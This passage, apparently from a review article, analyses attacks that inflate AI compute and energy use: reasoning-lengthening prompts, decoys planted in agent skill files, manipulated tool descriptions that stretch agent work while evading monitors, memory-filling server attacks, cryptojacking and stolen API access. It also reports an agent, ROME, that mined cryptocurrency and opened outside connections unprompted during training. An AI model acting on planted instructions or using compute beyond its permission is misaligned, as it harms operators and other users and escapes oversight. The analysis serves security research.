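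Training the puzzle writer raised the average output by 54 per cent, from 12,201 to 18,759 tokens. But puzzles from another language model without this training produced an average output of 13,904 tokens. On GPT-5, they produced 6,400 tokens, only slightly fewer than ReasoningBomb's 6,783. Puzzles with the 128-token limit worked better on GPT-5, producing an average of 9,746 tokens.

The paper also gives a figure of 286.7 times, the ratio of output tokens to prompt tokens. This is not an amplification factor, because it does not compare an attacked request with an ordinary one. The competition problems have a ratio of 96.6 without any attack.

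The ratio can also rank attacks in the wrong order. The 286.7 ratio comes from the shorter puzzles, which averaged 60 tokens and produced 17,096 output tokens. The puzzles with the 256-token limit produced more output, 18,759 tokens, but their ratio was only 103.7 because their prompts were longer. Reading a prompt token takes far less energy than writing an output token, so dividing by the prompt length gives a poor measure of the energy a request uses.

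Li and colleagues compared the lengths of answers to ThinkTrap prompts only with those from other attacks, not with those from ordinary questions. They tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens. The attack could reach this limit on all eight. For four of them, the search used only about 10,000 tokens, and the cost for DeepSeek-R1 was about two US cents. But in the ReasoningBomb tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 6,407 tokens on everyday reasoning questions, so an answer of 4,096 tokens is not unusual for that model.

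ThinkTrap prompts also transferred poorly. Those built for a small DeepSeek model mostly produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, but they still worked on other models trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 data.

ExtendAttack made o3's responses to HumanEval programming tasks more than 2.5 times as long. This is the highlighted result from its developers' tests on four models and four datasets.

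Wang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison with unaltered questions from the same datasets. Their headline factor of 26.1 appears to be the longest attacked answer divided by the longest ordinary one for DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics. Dividing the averages gives these factors, where SVAMP and GSM8K contain school-level word problems and MATH contains competition problems:

| Model | SVAMP | GSM8K | MATH |
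|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.8 | 12.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 8.6 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| o3 | 14.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The median is 4.8. The evolved questions produced answers 1.3 to 5.4 times as long as those to questions that merely lacked a premise, so the search lengthens answers beyond ordinary overthinking.

The baselines are less certain, because DeepSeek-R1's ordinary answers to SVAMP problems averaged 202 tokens in the main test but 685 in a second test. For the second test, the team evolved questions on a smaller model and reused them on four target models, with factors ranging from 2.3 to 8.1.

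Attacks also perform very differently when other researchers test them. Kumar and colleagues found that ReasoningBomb raised o1's reasoning only from about 920 to 1,100 tokens, while OverThink raised it to 13,500. Liu and colleagues found that OverThink averaged 7,928 output tokens, less than half as many as ReasoningBomb, although OverThink did better on GPT-5. The setting may explain part of the difference, since OverThink's developers tested documents that accompany someone else's question, while ReasoningBomb's developers tested prompts that the attacker sends directly.

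### What long reasoning does to a server

Long reasoning also delays other users. Liu and colleagues simulated a server with eight data-centre GPUs where a tenth of the requests were ReasoningBomb puzzles. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer, the puzzles took 64 per cent of the computing time and halved the number of ordinary requests the server could complete. Lowering the limit to about 4,000 tokens reduced the puzzles' share of computing time to 27 per cent.

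The ordinary requests in this simulation were short factual questions. If they had been everyday reasoning questions, with the ratio of 4.4 from the main tests, the attacker's share would have been about a third. The simulated server also handled requests one at a time instead of in batches.

Li and colleagues tested ThinkTrap on a small server with four consumer GPUs, sending it ten attack prompts a minute. After about 80 prompts, the KV caches of unfinished answers had filled the available memory, and many requests failed or timed out. Limiting answers to 1,024 tokens made almost no difference. A limit of 128 tokens kept the server stable but would make a reasoning model almost useless.

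### Models released in 2026

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, but Kumar and colleagues have since tested OverThink on several newer ones. They planted decoys in skill files, which tell a coding agent how to carry out a type of task. Reasoning rose by a factor of 4.3 in OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4 and 12.7 in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, and the finished programs still passed all their tests. Pictures with distracting details had a smaller effect, increasing reasoning by a factor of 1.5 in Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.7 in Kimi K2.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another newer model, was also vulnerable to Chatter Attack.

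The team also claims that newer generations are more vulnerable. Under attack, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. This comparison does not account for how much each model writes on ordinary questions, so Fable 5 may reason for longer in general. The evidence from OpenAI's models is mixed, since GPT-5 wrote more than the older o3-mini under attack on FreshQA but considerably less on SQuAD.

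There is little public evidence of how providers have responded. On 10 October 2025, Li and colleagues reported ThinkTrap to the providers of all the models they had tested, but their paper does not mention a reply or a fix. OverThink has been public since February 2025, and it still worked in the tests on Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4, which were released about a year later.

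## Attacks on agents and on servers shared by many users

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It writes a request to a tool such as a search engine, software runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the text again to decide its next step. The output limit usually applies to each step separately, so an attacker who causes extra steps can make an agent write far more than the limit allows for one answer.

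### How an agent's costs add up

Suppose each tool call adds k tokens to the text. Over N calls, the model reads

k × (1 + 2 + … + N) = k × N(N + 1)/2

tokens, because it reads everything again each time. Ten calls that add 1,000 tokens each come to 55,000 tokens, not counting the original instructions. A hundred such calls come to about 5 million.

Prompt caching removes most of this repetition. The server keeps the KV cache between steps, so the model processes only the new tokens. In the example, it processes 10,000 tokens instead of 55,000, or 82 per cent fewer. But the cache occupies memory while the tool runs, and the model still has to read the cache for every token it writes.

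Rereading takes less energy than these totals suggest. At the rates Ruf and Detyniecki measured for one request at a time, processing 55,000 input tokens would take about 500 joules, as much as writing about 70 output tokens. An attacker can therefore waste more electricity by making the agent write long tool calls than by making it reread text. The difference is smaller on a busy server, where batching reduces the energy for each written token.

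### Tools that prolong the work

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on agents through their tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which a tool server sends the agent a written description of each tool. The attacker must control such a server or impersonate one that the agent already uses. They don't need access to the model or the user's question, but the attack starts only when the agent chooses the attacker's tool.

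The attacker changes only the text the agent sees. The altered descriptions present a one-step job as a multi-stage procedure and require long filler text with each call. The server reports progress until the last stage, then returns the real result, so the agent can still complete its task. An automated search tries small changes to the wording and keeps those that prolong the work without making the agent fail.

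The team tested six models on two sets of single-tool tasks. The baseline was the unmodified tool server. The table shows the results for one set, BFCL. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the attack worked as intended and the agent still succeeded.

| Model | Ordinary tokens | Attacked tokens | Factor | Success, ordinary (%) | Success, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 87 | 57,255 | 658 | 83.8 | 78.2 |
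| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 157 | 68,464 | 436 | 95.4 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 195 | 77,052 | 395 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 389 | 67,656 | 174 | 88.8 | 83.3 |
| Seed-32B | 950 | 90,298 | 95 | 98.0 | 92.4 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 770 | 67,585 | 88 | 98.5 | 82.7 |

The paper describes the factor of 658 as an increase in cost per query, but the factor measures output tokens, not money or energy. Mistral Large has the highest factor, even though it produced the fewest tokens under attack, because its ordinary tool calls were so short. On ToolBench, the other set of tasks, the factors ranged from 66 to 483. Output exceeded 60,000 tokens in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task set, although each step was limited to 16,384 tokens.

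Energy use rose by a factor of about 100 to 560. The team measured it by summing each device's power draw over time, on a machine with eight H200 GPUs that handled 25 tasks at once. For Llama-3.3-70B on ToolBench, energy use rose from 5.6 to 3,159 watt-hours, a factor of 561, while output tokens rose by a factor of 315.

The paper does not say whether these readings are for one task or a whole run. If they are for one task, the attacked agent used 139 joules per output token, about 20 times the rate Ruf and Detyniecki measured. The larger model explains part of that gap, but the reading may also include energy the machine used for other tasks at the same time. The ratios are therefore better evidence than the watt-hours.

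The attack also slowed down other users. The share of KV cache memory in use, typically under 1 per cent, rose to between 35 and 74 per cent, and an ordinary workload on the same machine ran at about half its normal speed.

Monitoring programs flagged fewer than 3 per cent of the attacked runs as suspicious, probably because the long calls looked like part of the task. A limit on tokens or calls would cap the extra work. The researchers used a simulated agent and placeholder tool results, so they did not show how often the attack would succeed against a commercial agent. *Clawdrain* (2026) also uses chains of tool calls to exhaust tokens in agents that run on the OpenClaw software.

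### Agents that keep calling one another

Agents can also use other agents as tools. If one agent's reply prompts another call, the exchange can continue until it reaches a limit on calls, time or spending. Gu and colleagues point out that users share the system that handles these calls, so the extra load affects other users as well as whoever made the request.

More calls mean more computation, but how much more depends on the length of each call. Any delay to other users includes time their requests spend waiting in queues, which uses little energy.

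### How a server shares its memory

Commercial servers usually process requests by continuous batching. The server runs one writing step for all active requests, then removes those that have finished and admits new ones in their place. With older methods, a short request had to wait for the longest one in its batch.

All active requests share the memory for the KV cache. Each token needs

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

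of memory. Heads are parallel parts of a layer, and the factor of 2 is there because the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values. A model with 36 layers, 8 such heads per layer and 128 two-byte numbers per head needs about 147 kilobytes per token, so a request with 10,000 tokens occupies about 1.5 gigabytes. A GPU with 20 gigabytes to spare could hold only 13 such requests at once.

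*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much long answers delay other users of a shared server. The team ran Qwen3-8B with vLLM on one GPU, with LoopLLM attacks making up half to three-quarters of the requests. Other users waited only about 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for their first token, and each further token took about 7 per cent longer. A long answer occupies one place in the batch, and the server can still process short requests in the others.

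This protection requires enough free memory. In the team's main experiment, LoopLLM filled the KV cache and raised the average wait on the same model from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds.

### Fill and Squeeze

The team's own attack, Fill and Squeeze, fills the shared memory. In the "fill" phase, the attacker sends requests that produce long answers. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the next request needs more memory than is free, all the requests behind it wait too, even short ones that would fit.

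In the "squeeze" phase, the attacker adds small requests to keep the memory full. The server then has to interrupt a running request, discard its KV cache, and later recompute everything that request had already processed, so a few extra tokens can cause a lot of repeated work. The attacker can estimate how full the memory is from the speed of their own replies, because each token takes longer to generate when the cache is fuller.

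The table shows the average wait for the first token, in seconds. The attack can use different prompts to produce long answers, and the last two columns show the wait when the attack uses plain requests and when it uses ExtendAttack's encoded questions.

| Model | No attack | LoopLLM | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze, plain | Fill and Squeeze, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
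| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 3.46 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.08 | 1.07 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

The paper's summary reports waits 75 to 742 times as long as without an attack, which matches the plain version on the Qwen and Gemma models. The table gives much less support for the claim in the introduction of a slowdown of 20 to 280 times compared with existing attacks. Compared with the more effective of the two older attacks shown for each model, the encoded version made the wait 20 times as long on Qwen, 10 times on Gemma and only 1.2 times on DeepSeek, where ExtendAttack alone had already made users wait 166 times as long as normal.

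Averages also don't show how unevenly the attack affects users. With the plain version on Qwen, the average wait was 11 seconds, but the slowest 1 per cent of requests waited at least 400 seconds.

These results measure waiting time and don't show how much extra energy the server used. Repeating discarded work uses energy, but a request only waiting for memory requires almost no computation. On Gemma, the plain version of Fill and Squeeze interrupted 1,367 requests and LoopLLM interrupted 3,414, yet the average wait was 28 times as long under Fill and Squeeze. The longer wait therefore came mainly from the blocked queue, not from more repeated work.

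The attack relies on the server's default settings and on there being no memory limit for each user. Spreading the model over more GPUs made the attack harder because it left more room for the cache, and with eight GPUs an attack of the same strength no longer worked. The attack was easier during busy periods, when ordinary requests had already filled part of the memory. Schedulers that let short requests go ahead or divide capacity fairly would remove much of the blocking.

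### Inputs that create work for later models

Many AI systems pass an input through a chain of models. Safety filters are also models, and attackers can overload them, which harms other users of the same service.

In a chain of models, each model's work is the work per item multiplied by the number of items it processes, and the total is the sum across all the models. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this to attack systems that analyse pictures. In one example, an object detector sends each person it finds to a face recogniser, which needs about 10 billion operations per person, and each car to a licence-plate reader, which needs 332 billion per car. Making the detector report a car that isn't there therefore adds about 32 times as much work as making it report a person who isn't there.

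AESOP first ranks the routes through the chain by how much work an attacker could add. It then alters the picture so that the detector reports many objects of the kind that leads to the top-ranked route. The table compares the resulting increases with those from the best of three older attacks, which target only the detector.

| System | Operations, best older attack | Operations, AESOP | Time, AESOP |
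|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife camera | 22 | 2,028 | 419 |
| Expressway cameras | 117 | 2,408 | 263 |
| Smart home | 7.5 | 870 | 2.0 |
| Missing-child alerts | 112 | 622 | 4.9 |

The team also tested a traffic-monitoring system, but different parts of the paper give factors of 329, 983 and 1,254 for its operations. Phantom Sponges slightly reduced the work in the wildlife and smart-home systems, because extra objects add little work if they don't reach a model that needs a lot of computation.

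In the smart-home result, the attack seems to increase computation hugely while adding little delay. Li, Ji and colleagues explain that the system's last step is a large language model, which already takes most of the time and receives only a short summary of the earlier results. They conclude that the attack could multiply the computing bill by hundreds while users notice only a few seconds' delay.

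However, their count of operations apparently leaves out the language model. A model with 70 billion parameters, like the one they ran, needs roughly 140 billion operations to generate one token, but their count for an ordinary input to the whole smart-home system is only 3.25 billion. The attack added about 2,800 billion operations, which is what the language model would use to generate about 20 tokens. The factor of 870 therefore greatly overstates the increase for the whole system.

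The energy figures for the wildlife camera are also doubtful. The paper reports an increase from 0.04 to 1,720 joules per image, a factor of 43,000. Dividing these energies by the running times gives an average power of 2 watts for ordinary images and 195 watts for attacked ones. A desktop graphics card like the one in these tests draws far more than 2 watts even when idle, so the two energy figures may not measure the same thing.

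These systems used untrained models, so the team built a second traffic system from trained ones. Ten altered pictures made its licence-plate reader run 9,315 times instead of 6. Total operations rose 66-fold, and processing all ten pictures took 30 minutes instead of 17 seconds. Limiting the queues between models restored half to two-thirds of the normal speed, but only by discarding about 96 per cent of the detections.

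The largest increases also require access to the models' parameters. Images built using a similar detector multiplied the number of operations by 3.6 to 58, but the attacker still had to know how the models were chained together.

### Inputs that send work to a larger model

Some systems save energy by running a small model on the user's device and sending only difficult inputs to a larger model in the cloud. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked the rule that decides which inputs to send. In their main test, the small model answers if its confidence in its first choice exceeds its confidence in its second by a set margin. The attack alters a picture slightly to shrink the difference below that margin, so the device sends the picture to the cloud.

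The share of pictures sent to the cloud rose from 46.3 to 99.9 per cent, so demand for the large model rose by a factor of 2.16, close to the maximum possible, without any extra requests from users.

The small model took 1.3 milliseconds per picture on a device computer and the large one took 27.4 on a data-centre GPU. The average computing time per request was

1.3 + q × 27.4 milliseconds

where q is the share of pictures sent to the cloud. The attack roughly doubled it, from 13.9 to 28.7 milliseconds. If each run of the large model takes the same energy, the energy for computation also rises by at most a factor of about 2.2.

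Waiting times can rise much more because of queues. In a simple model with random arrivals, the average wait is

ρ / (μ × (1 − ρ))

where μ is the number of requests the server can handle per second and ρ is the share of its capacity in use. For a server that handles 36.5 requests per second, the wait is 47 milliseconds at 63 per cent of capacity, 364 at 93 per cent and 2.7 seconds at 99 per cent.

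The team simulated a more realistic queue with 50 picture requests per second, half of them from attackers. The attack raised demand on the cloud server from 63 to about 100 per cent of its capacity. The 99th-percentile delay for ordinary users' cloud requests rose about tenfold, from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, although the large model's workload rose by only about 60 per cent.

That factor depends heavily on the set-up. The simulated server could hold only 64 requests, which take about 1,750 milliseconds to process, and it rejected any beyond that. A longer queue would have allowed longer delays. With other arrival patterns, the factor ranged from 2.3 to 12.8, mostly because the delay before the attack was different. A server with plenty of spare capacity would have shown a much smaller increase.

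An attacker with less knowledge can still considerably raise the share of pictures sent to the cloud. Pictures built using another small model raised it to 69 per cent. An attacker who could see only where each picture went raised it to 88.5 per cent, using at most 31 tries per picture. An attacker free to choose the pictures would not need to alter them and could submit ones that already go to the cloud, as nearly half of the ordinary pictures did.

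## Cryptocurrency mining and stolen model access: what real incidents show

Researchers carried out the attacks described so far, mostly on their own servers. Evidence of criminal attacks comes from investigations into takeovers of companies' machines or accounts. The criminals in these cases mostly run ordinary software.

### Why criminals mine on other people's machines

Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Monero reward people for doing calculations. A miner combines a block of recent transactions with a number, runs the result through a function whose output looks random, and tries other numbers until the output falls below a target. The first to succeed adds the block to the currency's public record and receives new coins. Nobody knows a faster method than trial and error, so expected income depends on the number of tries:

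income per day = (h / H) × B

Here h is the number of tries the miner makes per second, H is the total per second for everyone mining that currency, and B is the value of the coins paid out each day. Most small miners join a pool, which combines their work and divides the coins in proportion to each miner's share of it. A thief can connect thousands of hijacked machines to the same pool.

Every mining attempt uses electricity. When mining becomes profitable, more people join, which raises the total hash rate H and lowers each miner's share. Honest miners therefore usually earn little more than they spend on power and hardware. A thief pays for neither, so they can profit from mining that would lose money for anyone else.

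AI servers are attractive because they contain so much computing power. Nvidia rates the most powerful version of its H100 GPU at up to 700 watts. Eight of them running at full power for a day use

8 × 0.7 kW × 24 h = 134 kWh

before cooling and the rest of the server. The DRAINCODE attack on coding assistants added 1.4 watt-hours to each completion, so it would take more than 90,000 attacked completions to add as much energy use as those eight GPUs have in a day.

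The thief's mining can add much less than 134 kWh to electricity use, because idle GPUs already draw some power. On a busy server, the mining mainly takes computing time from the owner's work, so the owner loses output while electricity use hardly changes.

Many mining programs don't use GPUs. XMRig, which appears in several of the cases below, mainly mines Monero, whose mining algorithm is better suited to CPUs than GPUs. An infected AI server may therefore use far less extra energy than its GPUs could draw.

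### How an intrusion runs

Intruders often find targets by scanning the internet for services that accept commands without a password or have a known flaw. AI software is often vulnerable because teams tend to install it quickly and secure it later. The Hacker News' *New NadMesh Botnet Hunts Exposed AI Services for Cloud Keys* (2026) describes a botnet (a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control) that searches for programs such as Ollama, which runs language models on the user's own hardware, and ComfyUI, which generates images.

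Even this botnet mostly used older routes. The Chinese security team XLab found that 30 per cent of the attack traffic it observed targeted Docker, which runs packaged software, and 22 per cent targeted Jenkins, which automates software builds. Less than 1 per cent used the Model Context Protocol, the standard that connects AI agents to tools, although the operator's software ranked that route first.

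Some servers also reveal what hardware they contain. Between March and May 2026, researchers at Lava found more than 2,000 servers that published readings from over 12,000 GPUs without requiring a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026). The readings included each GPU's model, how busy it was and how much power it drew, which a thief could use to pick out powerful, idle machines. Reading a GPU's status does not let anyone run a program on it, so Lava's figures don't measure intrusions.

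After getting in, the intruder installs a mining program and may remove rival miners. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes malware that deletes other miners, blocks connections to about sixteen mining pools, and sets each Nvidia GPU to accept only one program at a time. This last setting keeps rivals off the GPUs, but it could also stop the owner's image software from running and so alert the owner to the intrusion.

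Other thieves limit their mining, and therefore their income, to stay hidden. Akamai, an internet infrastructure and security company, studied an intruder on a decoy Ollama server. The mining program used at most half of the processor's capacity, and the malware gave its programs names similar to those of routine system processes. Every 15 minutes, a scheduled task restarted the malware if it had stopped.

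Halving the miner's speed halves the thief's daily income, so the thief earns more in total only if the miner then runs more than twice as long before discovery. The slower speed also roughly halves the extra energy the victim uses each day, whereas an attacker who wanted to waste electricity would run the machine at full power.

Finally, the pool sends the coins to the thief's wallet, an account that people can usually create without proving their identity. Defenders can interrupt the mining by blocking the addresses of known pools. The malware that Akamai studied avoided such blocking by routing its traffic through a peer-to-peer network.

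### Tesla and the Ray clusters

The methods of illicit cryptocurrency mining have changed little since a well-known early case at Tesla. In February 2018, the security company RedLock reported that intruders had entered a passwordless administration console for Tesla's cloud software. They installed mining software, kept processor use low and hid the address of their mining pool behind a commercial web service.

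The ShadowRay campaigns used the same kind of opening to reach AI hardware. Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. It runs any code submitted to it, without a password check. Its developers consider this a design decision because they expect operators to keep Ray on an isolated network, and the flaw remained unpatched two years after its disclosure (The Hacker News, 2025). The first wave of attacks ran from September 2023 to March 2024. In November 2025, the security company Oligo warned of a second wave, ShadowRay 2.0, in which attackers used hijacked clusters to help infect others.

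According to Wiz, a cloud-security company, the attackers first submit a test job that makes the cluster contact an address they monitor. The contact confirms that the cluster will run their code. They then count its processors and GPUs and look for stored passwords. They also use Ray's own scheduler to send malware to every working machine, so they can take over the whole cluster through one exposed entry point without exploiting another flaw.

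Oligo warned about clusters with Nvidia GPUs, but the miner it named, XMRig, usually mines on CPUs. The number of GPUs in those clusters is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity the mining used.

### PoeLLM

A campaign that began in April 2026 infected more than 3,400 servers, most of them in the United States and Western Europe. Black Lotus Labs, the research team of the network operator Lumen, named the malware PoeLLM because infected machines find their controller through a poem. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* explains that the malware reads a poem on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and picks out four words at fixed positions. It then uses a built-in list to convert each word into a number, and the four numbers form the internet address of the controlling server. The operator can move to a new server just by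 changing the four words, and had done so 11 times by the time of the report.

The first version of the poem appeared on 13 April. After brief testing, the operator began scanning widely in May, mainly for LiteLLM and Gotenberg. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes a company's requests to various language models, and Gotenberg converts documents to PDF. The researchers discovered the campaign in June through an attack on an Ivanti Sentry gateway that ran neither program. Companies use these gateways to control access to their networks.

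Infected servers ran two mining programs, XMRig and Iron, and also scanned for new victims. The operator later used some of the servers to try to break into login pages, apparently as an experiment. The motive seems to have been money. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that contact with a Russian mining service was the main thing the first 900 victims had in common.

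The attackers likely got into LiteLLM through a flaw for which a fix had been available since April, so many victims could probably have prevented the intrusion by updating. When Black Lotus Labs published its findings, three of the campaign's 12 control servers were still active and the malware was still spreading.

The total of 3,400 covers the whole campaign. Ankura (2026), a consulting firm that summarised the research, reports that about 800 systems were active per day at the peak. The total also doesn't show how many of the servers had GPUs. Most victims appeared to be running AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama, but a LiteLLM gateway only forwards requests and can run on an ordinary machine. Hundreds of other victims were running Gotenberg or Gitea, a program for managing code.

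Any energy estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the type of machine. The botnet would use about 1.9 megawatt-hours a day if mining added 100 watts to each of 800 servers, but about 108 megawatt-hours a day if each were an eight-GPU server mining at full power. Network traffic, which provided much of the evidence, can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

### Falsified GPU readings

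Operators usually monitor a GPU through software running on the same machine. The software reads the load, temperature and power draw from the GPU's driver and sends them to a monitoring system. An intruder with full control of the machine can change these readings before they reach the operator.

An operator who relied on the altered readings could miss the mining, but false readings don't change how much power the hardware draws or how much heat it gives off. Eight GPUs mining at full power draw 5.6 kilowatts even if the software shows them as idle, so a separate power meter would reveal the difference.

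An attacker could also hide a GPU's activity by crashing the monitoring software. Lava found that outsiders could crash Nvidia's monitoring program by sending it many requests at once, and reproduced the weakness in its own test. Hundreds of the exposed servers were vulnerable. This method is cruder than falsifying readings, which can look normal, because a crash would leave a gap in the records that an operator could notice.

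### Mining by an AI agent during training

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports a case of unauthorised cryptocurrency mining that involved no known thief. While Alibaba researchers were training ROME, an agent that writes code and uses software tools, the company's cloud firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including signs of mining.

The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. They then compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the traffic occurred when the agent was running code. They report that the agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted GPU capacity to mining, although it had not been instructed to do either. They explain the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward.

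The matching times are good evidence that the traffic came from the agent's sessions, but weaker evidence about why the agent mined. The account leaves unclear who would have received the coins and how mining could have helped the agent with its tasks, and something the agent downloaded could conceivably have contained a miner. The case shows that an operator can lose GPU time to mining without a break-in, and that network monitoring can detect it.

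### The victim's bill and the thief's income

Few investigations reveal both what mining cost the victim and what it earned, but one US prosecution did. In 2021, Charles Parks of Nebraska used false names and companies to open accounts with two cloud providers, persuaded them to give him more computing power, and did not pay. Prosecutors said he used more than $3.5 million worth of services to mine nearly $1 million worth of cryptocurrency. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024.

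The providers therefore lost about $3.50 in services for every dollar's worth of coins. The $3.5 million is a sale price, which also covers hardware, staff and profit, so it overstates what the providers spent on electricity. Parks also controlled large accounts and did not need to hide a miner on someone else's busy machine, so other miners' ratios could be very different.

The bill for a hijacked server can far exceed the cost of its electricity. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 134 kWh that eight GPUs use in a day costs about $13. Renting the same server for a day at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour costs $576. The victim pays that whole rental charge on top of their usual bill if the thief starts new machines in their cloud account, but may pay nothing extra if the thief mines on a server they already rent at a fixed price.

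### How LLMjacking works

Access to a commercial language model is also worth money, and stealing it takes less effort than running a mining operation. A program identifies itself to the model's provider with an API key, which works like a password. Anyone who has a valid key can send requests, and the provider bills the key's owner. In 2024, the security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for this kind of theft. The term also covers the unauthorized use of models that a company has left unsecured on its own servers.

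A thief with a stolen key raises energy use in the provider's data centre, and the victim sees only a bill. If the thief uses an exposed server instead, the computation runs on the victim's own hardware and electricity.

The most detailed account of stolen keys is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant investigated several such thefts that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and Asia. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes how the thefts worked.

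Some thieves collect keys that programmers have accidentally published with their code. More often, they start with a stolen credential for a company's cloud account. One group set up a fake sign-up page that tricked visitors into pasting data that contained an active access token. The token let the group in without a password or a second login check.

The thieves then test the stolen credentials. One group sent requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts. Others searched databases and code for more credentials, or created extra accounts so they could return. One of these accounts was disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills.

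Even companies that don't use AI can become victims. In several of the incidents, the AI services in the victim's account were switched off until the thieves used the stolen access to turn them on. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's description of one intruder who signed victims up for pay-as-you-go use of expensive models. This intruder kept creating and deleting accounts to get around rate limits, and checked the victims' billing pages to see how the charges were growing.

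Billing practices can delay the discovery of stolen access. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, many providers do not limit how many tokens an account can use, because a cut-off could interrupt a customer's work. They bill for usage afterward, so the customer may not learn of the theft until the thief has used a huge number of tokens.

### The resale market

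Many thieves don't use the models themselves. Google found that some groups specialise in breaking into companies while others run what it calls LLM mixers. These services pool stolen keys and charge customers to send requests through them. If one key stops working, a mixer can use another.

One mixer, Jet Night, offered unlimited use for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate plan. Google believes Jet Night can profit at that price only by using stolen keys. The discount alone is weak evidence, but Google also linked the service to someone who supplied it with stolen keys. Jet Night told its customers about several outages, which probably happened because victims had discovered the thefts and cancelled their keys.

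Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, documented a similar chain in an operation it named Bizarre Bazaar. The criminals scanned for exposed model servers, checked which ones worked and sold access at a discount. Unit 42 describes a larger grey market of cheap resellers known as transfer stations. It attributes their growth to the high price of leading models and to rules that keep those models out of some countries.

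Demand for stolen AI accounts appears to have grown during 2026. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google's threat-intelligence group, said his team saw only a handful of incidents at the start of the year and now sees a whole criminal ecosystem. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy*, a Polish report on his briefing, adds that average prices for AI accounts on criminal forums more than doubled in 2026. Collier said buyers pay well for company accounts but little for private ones.

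### How quickly the charges can grow

Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports that some of the companies Mandiant helped incurred more than $100,000 in unauthorised charges in a single day, and that the total reached $1 million at some of them. In the best-documented case, a supplier of keys to Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million.

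That comes to at least 17 calls a second, at just under $2 each. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, $2 buys 200,000 tokens. A short chat uses far fewer, but an agent that rereads a long history at every step could use that many. The average cost per call is therefore consistent with customers using the models for long programming tasks, though the published accounts do not describe what the calls contained.

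The reseller's income per customer was very small compared with these charges. At $60 a month, Jet Night would need almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in $1 million, and each monthly fee would cover only about 30 calls at the average price in this case. The service could still be very profitable because it paid much less than the victim did for the same access, or nothing.

LLMjacking can run up charges much faster than mining because someone with a stolen key can send requests from one computer and have them run on the provider's large pool of machines. At the rental price assumed above, a miner would need about 174 eight-GPU servers to cost a victim $100,000 in a day. Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to cryptojacking because reselling access brings in money quickly while the victim pays the bill.

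Miners earn a little each day, so they benefit from staying hidden for months. Resellers, by contrast, have reason to use a stolen key heavily before someone cancels it, because their customers send requests that the victim may soon notice.

The number of requests is a poor measure of how much computation a thief used. In May 2026, an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through a stolen cloud identity in two minutes, about a hundred times the average rate in the Jet Night case, before the provider's rate limit slowed the traffic. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* reports the case, citing the 2026 threat report from the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave no final bill, and the requests varied widely in length, so the burst could have cost far more or far less than the same number of requests in the Jet Night case.

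### Intruders who run their own AI systems

Some intruders use the stolen computing power themselves. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* reports one case that Google described in September 2026. The intruder entered a company's cloud account with an access token a developer had accidentally exposed. They switched on Google's AI service, installed their own gateway and agent software, and made it reachable from the internet. They also requested a larger GPU quota in the victim's name and kept several large machines running at the victim's expense.

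That intruder also used an AI system to go through the victim's data, so the damage went beyond the computing bill. Google suspects that UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, has run AI models in cloud accounts it had broken into. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that this let the group use its victims' computing power and made its activity harder for outsiders to monitor.

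These cases fall between cryptojacking and LLMjacking. The intruders rent or occupy whole machines, as miners do, but they want a model's output. The machines use electricity the whole time they run, even when they are not processing requests.

### How reliable the figures are

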